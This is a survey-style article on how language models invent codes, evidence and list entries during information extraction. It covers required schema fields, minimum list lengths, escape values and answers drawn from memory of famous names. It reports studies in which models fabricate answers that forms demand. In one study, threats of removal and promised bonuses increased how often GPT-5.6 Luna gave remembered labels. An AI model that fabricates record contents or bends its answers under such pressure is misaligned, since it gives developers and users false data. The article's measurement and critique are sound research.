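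Rare concepts led to invented codes only slightly more often than common ones. The correlation between how often a concept occurs in a large set of discharge summaries and how often it led to an invented code was -0.04. Specific concepts led to invented codes slightly more often than general ones, with a correlation of 0.09. Both effects are statistically significant but tiny.

The models also invented more codes when they were given the correct phrases than when they had to find the phrases and write them out. For Claude Opus 4.6, invented codes rose from 10.9% to 13.6% of all codes. The set-up offers a plausible explanation for this result, which Born and colleagues call paradoxical. Models that choose their own phrases can skip the hard ones, and these models found only 32 to 55% of the annotated phrases. When the phrases were supplied, the prompt required exactly one code for each.

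Giving models a way to signal uncertainty did not clearly help. In the set-up with character positions, the prompt let a model write nine zeros if it was uncertain, but the two Claude models still had their highest rates of nonexistent distinct codes in that set-up. The nine zeros can't explain those rates, because they count as at most one distinct code.

Nearly all the invented codes are easy to catch. Depending on the model and set-up, 96 to 99% of the distinct nonexistent codes were malformed, usually because the last digit did not match the checksum. (The paper's conclusion gives the malformed share as about one third, which contradicts its table.) But a filter that deletes malformed codes would leave a gap in the record where the right code should be.

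#### What retrieval changed

In the fourth set-up, the model first lists the medical phrases without codes. A program then converts each phrase into a vector and finds the five SNOMED CT concepts whose names have the most similar vectors. Finally, the model receives these candidates with their codes and picks one, or writes nine zeros if none fits. GPT-5.2 returned no nonexistent codes in this set-up, and each Claude model returned one.

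F1 was much lower than when models gave the wording of each phrase and supplied the code themselves, dropping from 61.2% to 22.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. The second step is probably part of the reason. A model cannot pick the right code if it is not among the five retrieved, and the search may miss it when the text uses an abbreviation like "MCV", which has little in common with a full medical name. Born and colleagues did not tune the retrieval, so a better search might do much better.

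By another measure, however, retrieval improved all three models. For each concept, this measure divides the number of characters labelled by both the model and the gold annotation by the number labelled by either. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, rose from 9.0% to 14.6%. The study therefore clearly shows that retrieval removes invented codes, but it doesn't establish whether retrieval makes the answers worse overall.

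#### Invention as a share of the errors

Even in this task, most wrong codes were real ones. When the models received the correct phrases, each phrase got one code, so the errors can be divided exactly. Let H be the share of nonexistent codes and A the accuracy among the codes that do exist. Then:

overall accuracy = A × (1 − H)

Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced nonexistent codes 19.3% of the time, and 48.1% of the existing codes it produced were correct, giving an overall accuracy of 38.8% and an error rate of 61.2%. Nonexistent codes therefore made up 32% of its errors, compared with 25% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20% for GPT-5.2. The other 68 to 80% of errors were existing codes that did not match the gold annotation.

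#### The test set and the authors' product

The seven authors all work at Emtelligent, a company that sells one of the systems in the comparison. They also re-annotated the test set with the company's software. They had reason to revise it, because the original annotators had labelled identical phrases inconsistently and covered only part of SNOMED CT. They then used Claude Haiku 4.5 to remove 13% of the software's labels as doubtful, and merged the rest with the original annotation, giving the new labels priority where the two overlapped.

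Born and colleagues acknowledge that this favours their product, and they present its F1 of 89.9% as an upper bound rather than a fair result. The next best system, the open-source program KIRI, reached 77.6%, but they had retrained it on the updated training annotations, while the language models saw no examples.

Accuracy and F1 depend on the annotation, but the rates of nonexistent codes do not, since anyone can look the codes up in the official release. In one discharge summary, the original annotators had linked "Creat" to the code for a creatinine measurement, while the new annotation uses the code for a creatinine measurement in serum. A model that agreed with the original annotators would now be marked wrong. Some of the errors with existing codes are probably disagreements of this kind.

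### Small models and invented evidence

The size of the model matters too. *ConstructCIE* (Nguyen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset built from 530 US government reports on construction accidents. Two experts in construction safety marked the passages that explain each accident, such as "unsecured work tools". A model must name the type of accident and then copy the evidence for up to seven kinds of factor, including equipment, behaviour and management.

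Nguyen and colleagues compared joint extraction, where the model returns all the factors in one answer, with individual extraction, where it handles one factor at a time and first decides whether that factor is present. They counted an answer as a hallucination if they could not match it to any part of the report, even when ignoring capitalization and small formatting differences.

| Model | Invented, share of errors (joint) | Invented, share of errors (individual) |
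|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 28.8% | 87.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion | 19.4% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 14.9% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 2.4% | 2.0% |

These are shares of errors, so a high share doesn't necessarily mean that a model invents text often. The smallest Llama does, however. Its F1 in individual extraction was between 1.2% and 4.6% under exact matching, so nearly everything it returned was an error, and most of that text was not in the report. It scored only 7% to 15% on a looser measure, which requires an answer to contain just the key words of the gold passage, so few of the invented passages can have been faithful paraphrases. The largest Llama scored as high as 78% on the looser measure, so some of its "hallucinations" may be rewordings of the report.

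Individual extraction may encourage invention because it creates more null instances, where the report contains nothing to extract. For example, only 6.4% of the reports describe a management failure, and 26.6% describe an equipment problem. But the Qwen models answered the same questions and rarely invented anything, so individual extraction can't be the whole explanation.

The Qwen models' most common error, at 43 to 53% of the total, was choosing text from the report that did not match any gold passage. Wrong boundaries were usually the next most common. Two fine-tuned taggers that Nguyen and colleagues included for comparison invented nothing, as expected, but 32% and 44% of their errors were also real text from the wrong place. Choosing the right passage is therefore hard for both kinds of system, but only the generative models invented evidence.

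### Labels built from the wording of the text

Some labels that look invented come directly from the text. Rathore, Ray and Kumar (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Zeolite Synthesis Event Extraction (ZSEE)*, tested six models on 1,530 sentences about making zeolites, minerals that industry uses as catalysts. The models had to assign each step to one of 16 event types, such as "Add", "Stir" or "Heat", and the basic prompt defined all 16.

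Rathore and colleagues report that a model gave the event type "Disperse", which is not on the list, for a sentence saying that samples "were dispersed in the ammonium nitrate solution". The correct type is "Add", with "dispersed" as the word that expresses it. Models likewise created a "Mix" event from the word "mixed". In both cases, the model turned a word in the sentence into a label instead of choosing a listed event type, although Rathore and colleagues call this hallucination.

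Rathore and colleagues give examples of these errors but no counts. Their precision scores show that 84 to 90% of the event types the models returned with the basic prompt were correct, so at most about 10 to 16% could have been types outside the list. The true share is lower if the models also confused permitted types.

In most of the other examples, the text is real but has the wrong role or the wrong boundaries. A model returned "then" as the duration of a step, although the word only marks the order of events. Another answer was the whole clause "25 g of sodium silicate (26.5% SiO2) was added to 60 g water", where the annotators had marked only "added".

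### Concepts that go beyond the text

A model can also assign an existing label because it drew a conclusion that the text does not justify. In *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts*, Liu, Nishida and colleagues (2026) used language models to label biology passages with processes from an ontology, a structured vocabulary of concepts. Llama-3-8B broke each passage into short claims and named the processes involved. A program matched each name to the most similar concept in the ontology, and GPT-4o-mini then filtered the results. The program selects from existing concepts, so nonexistent codes are not the main concern.

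The team randomly selected 20 passages containing 37 gold concepts in total, and checked by hand all 104 answers that were not in the gold annotation. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Finding | Count | Share of all 104 |
|---|---|---|
| A partial observation taken as evidence for a broader process | 31 | 29.8% |
| Unstated steps of reasoning added | 28 | 26.9% |
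| Supported by the passage, but missing from the gold annotation | 18 | 17.3% |
| Triggered by a salient word | 11 | 10.6% |
| Right concept, but too general or too specific | 11 | 10.6% |
| Concept from an unrelated part of the ontology | 5 | 4.8% |

Of the 104 apparent errors, 59 were conclusions that went too far. Whether a conclusion goes too far is partly a matter of judgement, because the task explicitly includes concepts that a passage only implies. An expert reader might accept some of the inferences that the team rejected.

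The 11 answers that Liu and colleagues attribute to a trigger word are rare numerical evidence on keyword overfocus. In one example, a passage mentions "Shh", the name of a gene, and the model labels it "gene expression", although nothing in the passage concerns expression. Similarly, the word "testis" can lead to the label "male gonad development". Such cases make up 11 of the 86 real errors, or 12.8%, after excluding 18 gaps in the gold annotation. The sample is small, and the team identified the cause by reading the passages, not by removing the word and running the model again, so the figure reflects how often a trigger word seemed the best explanation.

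### Copying, recalling and model size

The clearest difference between the two patterns is whether the input contains the answer. A model could easily get a digit wrong in either a CVE number or a SNOMED CT code. But a threat report normally includes the CVE number, so the model can copy it, and at most 0.3% of the false vulnerability names in Qian's audit were absent from the report. A discharge summary contains "MCV" but not its code, so the model has to generate the code, and 10.9 to 19.3% of all the codes in the SNOMED CT study did not exist.

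That comparison involves different models and different kinds of document, so on its own it would only be suggestive. The retrieval test by Born and colleagues is better evidence because it used the same models on the same summaries. Once the prompt contained candidate codes, the models almost stopped inventing codes. In their remaining errors, they chose existing codes that did not match the gold annotation.

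Model size separately affects how much text a model invents. Within the Llama family, the share of invented text fell steadily as the models grew. The smallest Llama invented most of its evidence when it handled one factor at a time, even though every answer was available to copy from the construction reports. Size is not decisive across families, because Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters invented far less than a Llama almost eight times as large. The Qwen model belongs to a newer generation, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test which difference in training was responsible.

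There is less evidence that larger models are better at choosing the right text. GPT-6.1-Sol listed extra vulnerabilities about as often as the two low-cost models did, and almost all of these extras appeared in the report. Filtering out strings that were not in the report would therefore have removed almost none of its false positives.

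## Does a form that demands an answer make models invent one?

The models that Born and colleagues tested invented more medical codes when they had to assign one to every phrase, but in that set-up they also no longer chose the phrases. Two experiments from 2026 isolate the effect of the form by keeping the text the same and changing only which answers the form allows. They show that a form can cause false answers, though models differ greatly in their responses.

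### What a schema can require

Developers usually describe the output they want in JSON Schema, a standard notation for records with named fields. This simplified schema is for calls to a company's helpdesk:

```
"properties": {
  "customer_sentiment": {"enum": ["positive", "neutral", "negative"]},
  "main_complaints": {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"}, "minItems": 1},
  "representative_quote": {"type": "string"}
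},
"required": ["customer_sentiment", "main_complaints", "representative_quote"]
```

The last line makes all three fields required, so a record that lacks one is invalid. "enum" lists the only permitted values, and "minItems" sets a list's minimum length. Suppose nobody transcribed the call. The sentiment field has no value for "we don't know", and the other two fields can hold that answer only as text, such as "no quote available". A developer can solve this by adding an escape value, a permitted answer that means "nothing here". For example, the list of sentiment values could include "insufficient_evidence", and the quote could be a string or null.

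A schema that only appears in the prompt is a request, which a model can ignore. Constrained decoding enforces it. At each step the software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid record, removes all others, and rescales the remaining probabilities:

p′(t) = p(t) / (sum of p over all permitted tokens)

Suppose a model is filling in the sentiment field and gives "unknown" a probability of 90%, "negative" 6%, "neutral" 3% and "positive" 1%. For simplicity, this example treats each word as one token. "Unknown" is not on the list of allowed values, so the software removes it and rescales the others to 60%, 30% and 10%. The record will most likely contain "negative", with no sign that the model gave "unknown" a probability of 90%.

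Commercial services' rules affect how easily a developer can add escape values. OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, a guide for developers, requires every field to be marked as required, so developers make a field optional by permitting null. It also warns that the model will always try to fit the schema, "which can result in hallucinations" when the input is unrelated to the schema. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* permits up to 24 optional fields per request and up to 16 fields that accept more than one type, such as a string or null. It advises developers to keep schemas simple by making fields required where possible, which is sensible for speed but removes a way to leave a field empty.

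### Questions the input cannot answer

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) uses inputs that lack the information a model must report. Each of 40 invented social-media posts has engagement figures, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but no reply text. The model must describe how people reacted, and any specific description is a fabrication because the model can't see what anyone said.

Each of thirteen models answered the same question in three forms:

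1. Two to four sentences of prose.
2. A JSON record in which every field accepts an escape value.
3. A JSON record with required fields and no escape value, including a closed list for sentiment, a list of themes with a minimum length, and a representative quote.

A program scored the JSON records by checking the fields for specific values. A language model judged the prose, and a second judge agreed with it in 93% of cases (a kappa of 0.61). Nine of the thirteen models tested were open-weight (anyone can download them) and had up to 26 billion parameters. The other four were GPT-5.5 and three Claude models, all of which now have successors.

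| Model | Fabricated in prose | In JSON with escape values | In JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open-weight models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

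GPT-5.5 shows the effect most clearly. When it answered in prose, it almost always said there was no reply data. When it had to fill in required fields, it described a reaction in all 40 trials, for example by reporting that opinion was "mixed" and listing three themes. It could evidently detect that the information was missing, because it used the escape values in every trial that offered them.

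For most of the other models, the table gives little support to Usman's conclusion that the form itself causes hallucination. Eight of the nine open-weight models already fabricated in at least 82% of their prose answers, so their rates had little room to rise. Two of the Claude models fabricated less with required fields than in prose. Only one of the thirteen models showed a large jump from honest prose to false records.

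Usman also writes that all nine open-weight models ignored the escape values. Most did, but the larger Gemma used them often enough to lower its fabrication rate from 88% in prose to 60%. The escape values seem to have made Claude Haiku fabricate more. It refused to fill in the strict form in all 40 trials, but when escape values were available, it filled in the form and fabricated in 58% of trials.

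Most of the percentages are based on 40 trials each, which is enough to establish large differences. For GPT-5.5, the 95% confidence intervals are 0 to 13% in prose and 91 to 100% with required fields. A more serious limitation is that all the posts come from templates and lack the same thing, so the results don't show how often this problem would occur with real documents.

### When software enforces the schema

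The main experiment didn't force the models to follow the schema, so Usman reran five of the open-weight models with constrained decoding, both with and without escape values. The models fabricated in 98 to 100% of trials without escape values and in 100% of trials with them.

In the second version, the models never used an escape value for sentiment, themes or the representative reaction. (Usman counts 203 trials, although five models with 40 trials each make 200.) They used one 12 times for a fourth field, the level of controversy. In a typical case among those 12, the model labeled the sentiment positive, listed three themes, quoted a reaction that nobody wrote, and gave the controversy level as "insufficient_evidence".

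Usman takes this as a sign that the models avoid the escape value wherever using it would mean not giving an answer. The 12 cases show that the value was available, but nine came from Qwen2.5 and three from Llama 3.1. The other three models never used it in any field. A simpler explanation is that these small models rarely produce such a value at all, and that controversy is harder to guess from a count of likes than sentiment is.

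### An instruction against guessing

A developer might instead tell the model not to guess. Usman tested a system instruction that forbade the model to infer sentiment and asked it to say explicitly when reaction data was missing. In prose, the instruction cut fabrication from 39% to 4%. The 39% comes from an earlier wording of the task. The average for prose in the table above is 75%, so the starting rate seems to depend on the wording or on which models were tested.

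With required fields, the same instruction had no effect on four of the six models tested, including GPT-5.5, which still fabricated every time. Opus mostly avoided fabrication with or without the instruction. The fabrication rate of Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, fell from 100% to 0% because it wrote null in every field. The schema did not permit null, so this worked only because no software enforced the schema. Each model had only ten trials, enough to show that the instruction can fail completely but not to estimate how often.

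*Structured output generating meaningless data*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that GPT-5.2 filled an invoice record with made-up values when the input was empty or meaningless, although the prompt said to leave the fields at their defaults in that case. The developers could not reproduce this when they called the model directly through the API, so the report is only an anecdote.

### Closed lists and free text

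Usman repeated the test with 20 helpdesk tickets that gave details such as priority and earlier contacts but stated that the call had not been transcribed. GPT-5.5 again fabricated in 0% of answers in prose, 0% with escape values and 100% with required fields. This time Usman also scored each field:

| Required field | Type | Fabricated by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment | Closed list | 20 of 20 |
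| Main complaints | List with a minimum length | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quote | Free text | 0 of 20 |

A record counts as fabricated if any one field is, so the 100% comes from the closed list. For instance, GPT-5.5 reported that a customer was "frustrated" when the ticket had high priority and three earlier contacts. That is a guess from indirect evidence, and the form gave no way to mark it as one. In the quote field, GPT-5.5 wrote "no quote available", so the abstract's statement that the model "quotes customers it never heard" doesn't match this count.

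Usman concludes that models fabricate mostly in fields that leave no room for a disclaimer, and counts closed lists and lists with a minimum length among them. The evidence is strong for closed lists but weak for minimum lengths, since GPT-5.5 avoided inventing complaints in 17 of the 20 tickets. A list with a minimum length also has room for a disclaimer if its items are strings.

### Models that broke the format

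Some of the low rates for Claude models come from answers that ignored the required format. On the social-media posts, Haiku explained in prose every time why it could not fill in the fields, and Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials. On the tickets, Haiku and Sonnet each refused in prose in all 20 trials, while Opus returned valid JSON in its own format, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. When the tickets included the transcript, all four closed models filled in every field correctly, so the form alone did not cause the refusals.

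These answers are honest, but prose will cause an error in a program that requires a particular record. Opus's own record is easier to handle because software can at least read the reason. It is unclear whether models could still refuse in these ways under constrained decoding, because Usman tested only open-weight models with it. Anthropic states that a safety refusal overrides the schema, but a refusal because the evidence is missing may not count as a safety refusal.

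Sonnet fabricated a crowd's mood in 90% of trials but never a customer's feelings. Usman suggests that safety training teaches models to treat inventing a person's words as harmful but describing a crowd as summarizing. The ticket form also asked for a customer's quote from a call with no transcript, which makes it much more obvious that the information is missing. Either way, a good result on one kind of document doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

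Usman also argues that this resistance comes from training, not size, because Sonnet fabricated more than both the smaller Haiku and the larger Opus. Comparing three models from one company can show that size alone doesn't determine resistance, but not what does. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* describes a similar difference when a user asks for the weather without naming a place and the form requires one. Opus is much more likely to ask for the place, whereas Sonnet may guess one, such as "New York, NY".

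### Escape values on real transcripts

Models used escape values far more readily in *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (De and Pavuluri, 2026). The study used recordings of people reading neutral sentences aloud, such as one about a canoe, while holding one hand in cold or warm water. Seven models received only the transcript and were asked to rate the speaker's pain from 1 to 10. The form accepted null as a score and had a separate field for declining to answer. Declining was the right answer, because a simple classifier could predict pain to some extent from the sound of the voice but did no better than chance from the words.

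Six of the seven models declined in 99 to 100% of cases. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters declined in 91%, but only in 58% when the prompt did not say that declining was acceptable. Even that is far better than in *PhantomFill*, where the same model fabricated in every trial although escape values were available. This may be partly because a sentence about a canoe obviously contains nothing about pain, whereas thousands of likes suggest that people reacted somehow.

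The models declined less often when the prompt said that a doctor needed a number immediately and that declining was not an option. Averaged over three wordings of this demand, the refusal rate fell to 15% for Llama and 37% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but stayed at 96 to 97% for DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For GPT-5.2, it ranged from 18% to 100% depending on the wording. A test that uses a single wording, such as the one in *PhantomFill*, could therefore give very different results for some models if the wording changed.

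The form also had a field for confidence. When GPT-5.2 gave a score under this pressure, its average confidence was 0.27 out of 1, compared with 0.77 for Gemini. A program could use low confidence to discard most of GPT-5.2's forced scores, but a closed list of answers alone would not provide that warning.

### A minimum number of list entries

Most real documents contain some of the items a form asks for, but perhaps fewer than it demands. *Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026) tested this case on 558 documents from nine annotated collections, including emails, receipts, job advertisements and medical case reports. Each document contains between zero and six items of the kind requested. The models had to list these items under various conditions, with the number requested, k, set to 1, 3 or 5. Barali and Paudel registered their hypotheses and analysis before the full run. They tested eight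 open-weight models with 0.8 to 32 billion parameters, and used six others on hosted services for comparison.

In one example, Qwen3.5-9B had to list the requests in an email using a schema that required at least three, but the email contained only one. It returned that request, a remark from the next sentence that wasn't a request, and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan".

The main results are for documents that contain fewer items than a minimum of three or five. A list is too long if its entries, not counting repeats or placeholders such as "N/A", outnumber the items in the document. Even with no minimum, 34.5% of lists were too long. When the schema in the prompt showed a minimum but nothing enforced it, the share rose to 55.4%.

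Two comparisons link the increase to places in the list that the document had no items to fill. When a document had enough items to meet the minimum, setting one did not make the lists longer. Setting a maximum instead, which puts the same number in the schema, left the share of over-long lists almost unchanged at 35.7%.

Larger models were no less prone to producing over-long lists. When no minimum number of items was set, the 9-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 produced similar shares of over-long lists, 26.3% and 23.1%. With a minimum, the smaller model's share rose to 44.8% and the larger one's to 60.9%. Letting the 9-billion model reason before answering raised its share from 43–47% to 81–83%. A phrase search found that the reasoning behind 88–89% of its over-long lists included a statement that there were too few items.

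#### What the models added

As in the audits by Han and colleagues and by Qian, most of the extra entries were real text from the document. When the prompt set a minimum, 62.9% of the extra entries were real text of the wrong kind, such as "SUB TOTAL" in a list of purchases. The matching program classed 29.5% as invented, and a correction based on hand-labelled entries lowers this to 23.4%. The rest were mostly single items split into two. The shares were similar without a minimum, so setting one seems to produce more of the usual errors rather than a new kind.

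Checking whether each entry occurs in the document would catch nearly all the invented entries, but 46.6% of all the extra entries would pass because they are exact copies of text in it.

The answer lists deserve some caution because an AI assistant first applied the counting rules and one author then checked every decision. In a blind test on 40 documents, the two authors' counts matched the lists in 87.5% and 95% of cases. The effect was almost the same with the original annotators' counts.

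#### The more common minimum of one

Minimums of three or five are rare. Barali and Paudel examined 9,542 published schemas and found that 7.7% require at least one entry in a list of strings or records, but only 0.3% require two or more. A minimum of one is a problem only when a document has no items. On 105 such documents, models returned at least one entry in 34.9% of cases when there was no minimum, 42.3% when the prompt stated a minimum of one, and 82.4% when software enforced it.

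### How well the remedies work

Barali and Paudel tested several ways to keep models from inventing list items. The table's middle column covers only documents for which the same model's list had the right length when there was no minimum, so it shows how many correct lists each condition made incorrect.

| Condition | Lists too long | Too long, where the list was right before | True items missed |
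|---|---|---|---|
| No number given | 34.5% | 0% by definition | 17.0% |
| Maximum in the prompt | 35.7% | 5.0% | 20.9% |
| Minimum in the prompt | 55.4% | 35.2% | 18.2% |
| Minimum in the prompt, plus "fewer is fine" | 31.0% | 9.6% | 24.3% |
| Enforced minimum | 90.1% | 83.9% | 8.6% |
| Enforced minimum, with "N/A" permitted | 51.0% | 29.2% | 13.6% |

The 90.1% figure for an enforced minimum is nearly inevitable, because the software doesn't allow shorter lists and a model could avoid padding only by entering placeholders or repeating items.

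The "fewer is fine" instruction tells the model to list all available items if there are fewer than k. On average, it removed the effect of the minimum, but the models then missed more of the true items. It also didn't work for every model. Qwen3.5-27B still made 42.2% of its lists too long, compared with 23.1% without a minimum.

In *Padding to k*, permitting "N/A" under an enforced minimum lowered the share of padded lists from 90.1% to 51.0%, but the effect varied widely between models. Ministral 3, with 14 billion parameters, went from 97.2% to 24.3%, but it also missed 29.4% of the true items, up from 9.9%. The two smallest Qwen3.5 models hardly used "N/A" and still padded 89.6% and 83.0% of their lists. Both also fabricated in every trial of *PhantomFill*, although escape values were available. The results of the two experiments therefore agree for very small models, but *Padding to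 k* shows that larger open-weight models often do use an escape value, at least when the prompt says when to use it.

Asking the model again made the problem much worse. Many software libraries check a record against the schema and, if it fails, send the error message back to the model for another attempt. Barali and Paudel did this once for each list shorter than the minimum. For Qwen3.5-9B, 10.0% of these lists were over-long before the retry and 69.0% after it. For Kimi K3, a hosted model, the share rose from 14.0% to 78.3%. Most of the short lists had been acceptable before the software rejected them. Barali and Paudel did not test adding a note to the error message that a shorter list is fine.

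Stating a limit in words, such as "up to k", led to more lists that were too long than giving no number (42.7% against 34.5%), but it also led the models to shorten many very long lists. It gave the best F1 over all documents, 0.60 compared with 0.53 when no number was given.

### Is the model only following instructions?

If a developer's schema requires at least three entries but the document has only one, a model that returns three has arguably followed the schema, and the fault lies with the developer. People also make up answers when a website won't accept a form with an empty box.

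Barali and Paudel accept that this is partly right, but they decided in advance to count padding as a failure. They give three reasons. The instruction to list all the requests is about the document at hand, whereas developers write a schema before seeing any document. The data in a short list is correct, while a padded list is wrong even though it passes every format check. And if the minimum took priority, any filler would count as correct, including invented entries. They add that their main measure, the change in list length, doesn't depend on this choice.

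These are good reasons to regard the padded list as a bad result, but they don't show that the model misunderstood the request, because the two demands conflict. Removing the conflict is a better test. When the prompt said that fewer entries were fine, the share of spoiled lists fell from 35.2% to 9.6%, not far above the 5.0% when the prompt showed a maximum instead. Most of the padding under a displayed minimum therefore seems to come from following a badly written schema. GPT-5.5's results in *PhantomFill* fit this explanation, because it stopped fabricating as soon as the form had a truthful option.

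When a form accepts a true answer, the need to comply with it can't explain a false one, so the model contributes to the error as well as the form. With "N/A" permitted, the models could meet the minimum without making up entries, but they still padded 29.2% of the lists that they had got right without a minimum. Most of the small models in *PhantomFill* ignored the escape values almost completely.

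### Designing a schema

A developer should check each required field against a document that doesn't contain the answer. If no permitted value would be true of that document, the schema needs one that means the answer is missing, such as "insufficient_evidence". Fields with a fixed list of values need this most. A text value is easy to add and doesn't count towards Anthropic's limits on optional fields and fields with several types, whereas permitting null does.

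The prompt should also specify when to use the escape value, as the results for Llama 3.1 on the pain transcripts suggest. The model should then be tested to see whether it uses that value, with one set of documents that lack the answer and a matching set that contain it. The second set is necessary because a model that always answers "insufficient_evidence" would score perfectly on the first.

A model can write in a free-text field that something is missing, but the program that receives the record must recognise such entries. Otherwise it will store "no quote available" in the database as something a customer said. A null value is easier to handle, where the service permits it.

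Lists whose length depends on the document should have no minimum, not even a minimum of one if some documents may contain nothing to list. If another program needs three entries, it can add empty ones after the model has answered. Software that checks the records should also accept a short list instead of sending it back.

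## When do models answer from memory instead of the text?

Even when a model is allowed to answer "cannot determine", it can give an answer from its training instead of the text. For example, it can answer "actor" for Tom Hanks in a sentence about him joining the Riverside Choir, though the sentence doesn't mention his work. Wang and Song call this a memory shortcut. In October 2026 they tested for it in three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, using 121,594 prompts per model.

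### Famous names in invented texts

Wang and Song started with the 1,000 most-viewed English Wikipedia articles about people over the previous year. They removed five whose subjects were not individuals, such as a duo and a dynasty, and took facts about the other 995 people from Wikidata, a public database. They gave each person up to four control names: one with the same first name, one with the same surname, one that differed from the full name by a single edit, and an unrelated "synthetic" name that matched the person's region and gender.

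They then put each name into the same short texts about an ordinary person:

- An explicit contradiction gives facts that differ from the famous person's, such as "a 58-year-old plumber living in Winnipeg, Canada".
- An implicit contradiction conveys such facts through clues, such as a birth year and a habit of fixing leaking pipes.
- A silent text gives none of the facts. For example, the person has joined a choir and practises every evening.
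- A consistent text gives facts that match the famous person's.

The models had to choose an occupation, a country of residence, an age bracket and a gender from closed lists that each included "cannot determine". The prompt limited them to what the text "states or clearly implies". Every name appeared in identical text, so any difference in answers between a famous name and its controls must come from the name.

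The models recognised 93 to 99% of the famous names when given the names alone. But when the text contradicted the memorised facts, no model ever output a memorised label.

When the text didn't state a person's occupation, age or country, Claude and Gemini always answered "cannot determine". For famous names, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the remembered occupation 17.0% of the time, the remembered age bracket 14.9% of the time, and the remembered country 6.8% of the time. It never did so for synthetic names. Wang and Song chose their main comparisons using 300 of the famous people, and all three effects appeared again at similar sizes in the other 695.

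Luna gave 359 specific labels for famous people in texts that did not state their occupation, and 354 of them matched Wikidata. Names that shared only a first name or surname with a famous person produced no such labels, and names that differed by one edit produced them about 1% of the time, so Luna must have recognised the particular person. Wang and Song also report no effect for figures that Luna did not recognise, but there were only 14 of them. Even if Luna answered from memory 17% of the time for such figures, there would be about a 7% chance of seeing no remembered occupations among 14.

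The occupation effect also depended on the type of fame. It was 30.7 points for people with sustained public attention and 7.3 points for people whose page views came from a spike in a single month. The total number of views made no clear difference.

### Is a famous name evidence?

One of the texts that don't state an occupation reads "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden". Luna labelled her occupation as entertainment and explained that she "is identified as an entertainer". A person could defend this answer, because the prompt allows what the text clearly implies and most readers would assume that Sheryl Crow is the singer.

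Wang and Song don't count the name as evidence, because ordinary people share names with celebrities. Their standard prompt doesn't state this rule, so some of Luna's errors may come from a looser reading of the instructions. However, the other two models followed the rule every time, and Luna followed it for occupation in about 83% of cases. A researcher can't use labels that follow the rule for some celebrities but not for others.

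Shared names also weaken the result for contradicted texts. A text about a plumber in Winnipeg called Tom Hanks doesn't contradict anything a model learned about the actor, since they can be two different people. A harder test would use texts that contradict a fact about the world.

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) ran such a test with models that grade answers. Each model received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to judge the candidate only by the reference. The researchers then replaced the correct reference with a wrong one. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about the level of guessing, and it often rejected candidates that matched the wrong reference. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, and its largest drop on any of the four datasets was 2.8 points. Newer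 models can follow a text that contradicts what they learned in training, but older models that are still in use may not.

The evidence is less clear for longer documents that don't contain the answer. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) rewrote 100 Wikipedia introductions with invented names, numbers and dates. Some of their questions asked for information that neither the original nor the rewritten version contained. If models filled such gaps from memory, they should decline to answer more often when the names are invented. On the questions that required reasoning, two of the nine models did so, one declined less often, and six showed no clear difference. Wang and Song tested none of these nine models, so the results neither confirm nor refute the finding for Luna.

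### Threats and rewards in the instructions

Wang and Song next tested three versions of the prompt, each with a different added sentence. For the threat, they told the model that its labels would be checked against expert labels and that "Annotators with low accuracy are removed from the project". For the reward, they promised a bonus for every label other than "cannot determine". In the third version, they asked the model to work as fast as possible. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, Luna gave remembered labels for famous names than for synthetic ones in silent texts.

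| Field | Standard prompt | Speed | Threat | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 17.0 | 20.0 | 25.7 | 29.3 |
| Age bracket | 14.9 | 16.8 | 23.1 | 27.4 |
| Country | 6.8 | 11.0 | 16.6 | 14.6 |

For Claude and Gemini, the difference never exceeded 0.1 points under any of these instructions. All three models also still gave almost no remembered labels for the contradicted texts.

The reward's effect is easy to explain because the reward conflicts with the instruction to answer "cannot determine", much as a minimum list length conflicts with a short document. The threat's effect is more surprising, since the threat calls for accuracy and the accurate label is "cannot determine". Wang and Song suggest that Luna interprets accuracy as truth about the person. They recommend that prompts define accuracy as agreement with the text, which is sensible, but they didn't test such a prompt or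 a neutral extra sentence. The small effect of the speed instruction suggests that adding a sentence doesn't in itself account for most of the increase.

### Leadership ratings

Memory can also affect a judgement when the model has no remembered answer. Wang and Song presented similar texts as notes about job applicants and asked models to rate each applicant from 1 to 10 for a senior leadership role, "based only on the note". Some notes mentioned only hobbies and pets.

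With these sparse notes, giving the applicant a famous name raised Gemini's average rating by 0.28 points and Luna's by 0.22. Claude gave nearly everyone a 5, with or without a famous name. Gemini's increase also appeared in the 695 held-out figures. Luna's was only 0.15 points there and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so it remains unconfirmed.

Wang and Song describe Gemini's increase as 26%, but this percentage makes a small change look large because the average for ordinary names was only 1.08 on a scale that starts at 1. The result matters mainly because it shows that fame can influence a model's scores even when the model passes a test of factual labels. Gemini never gave a remembered occupation, even in this task.

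Adding a sentence saying that the applicant had once met a celebrity briefly at an airport raised Luna's rating by 0.19 points when the note was sparse and lowered it by 0.25 points when the note was detailed.

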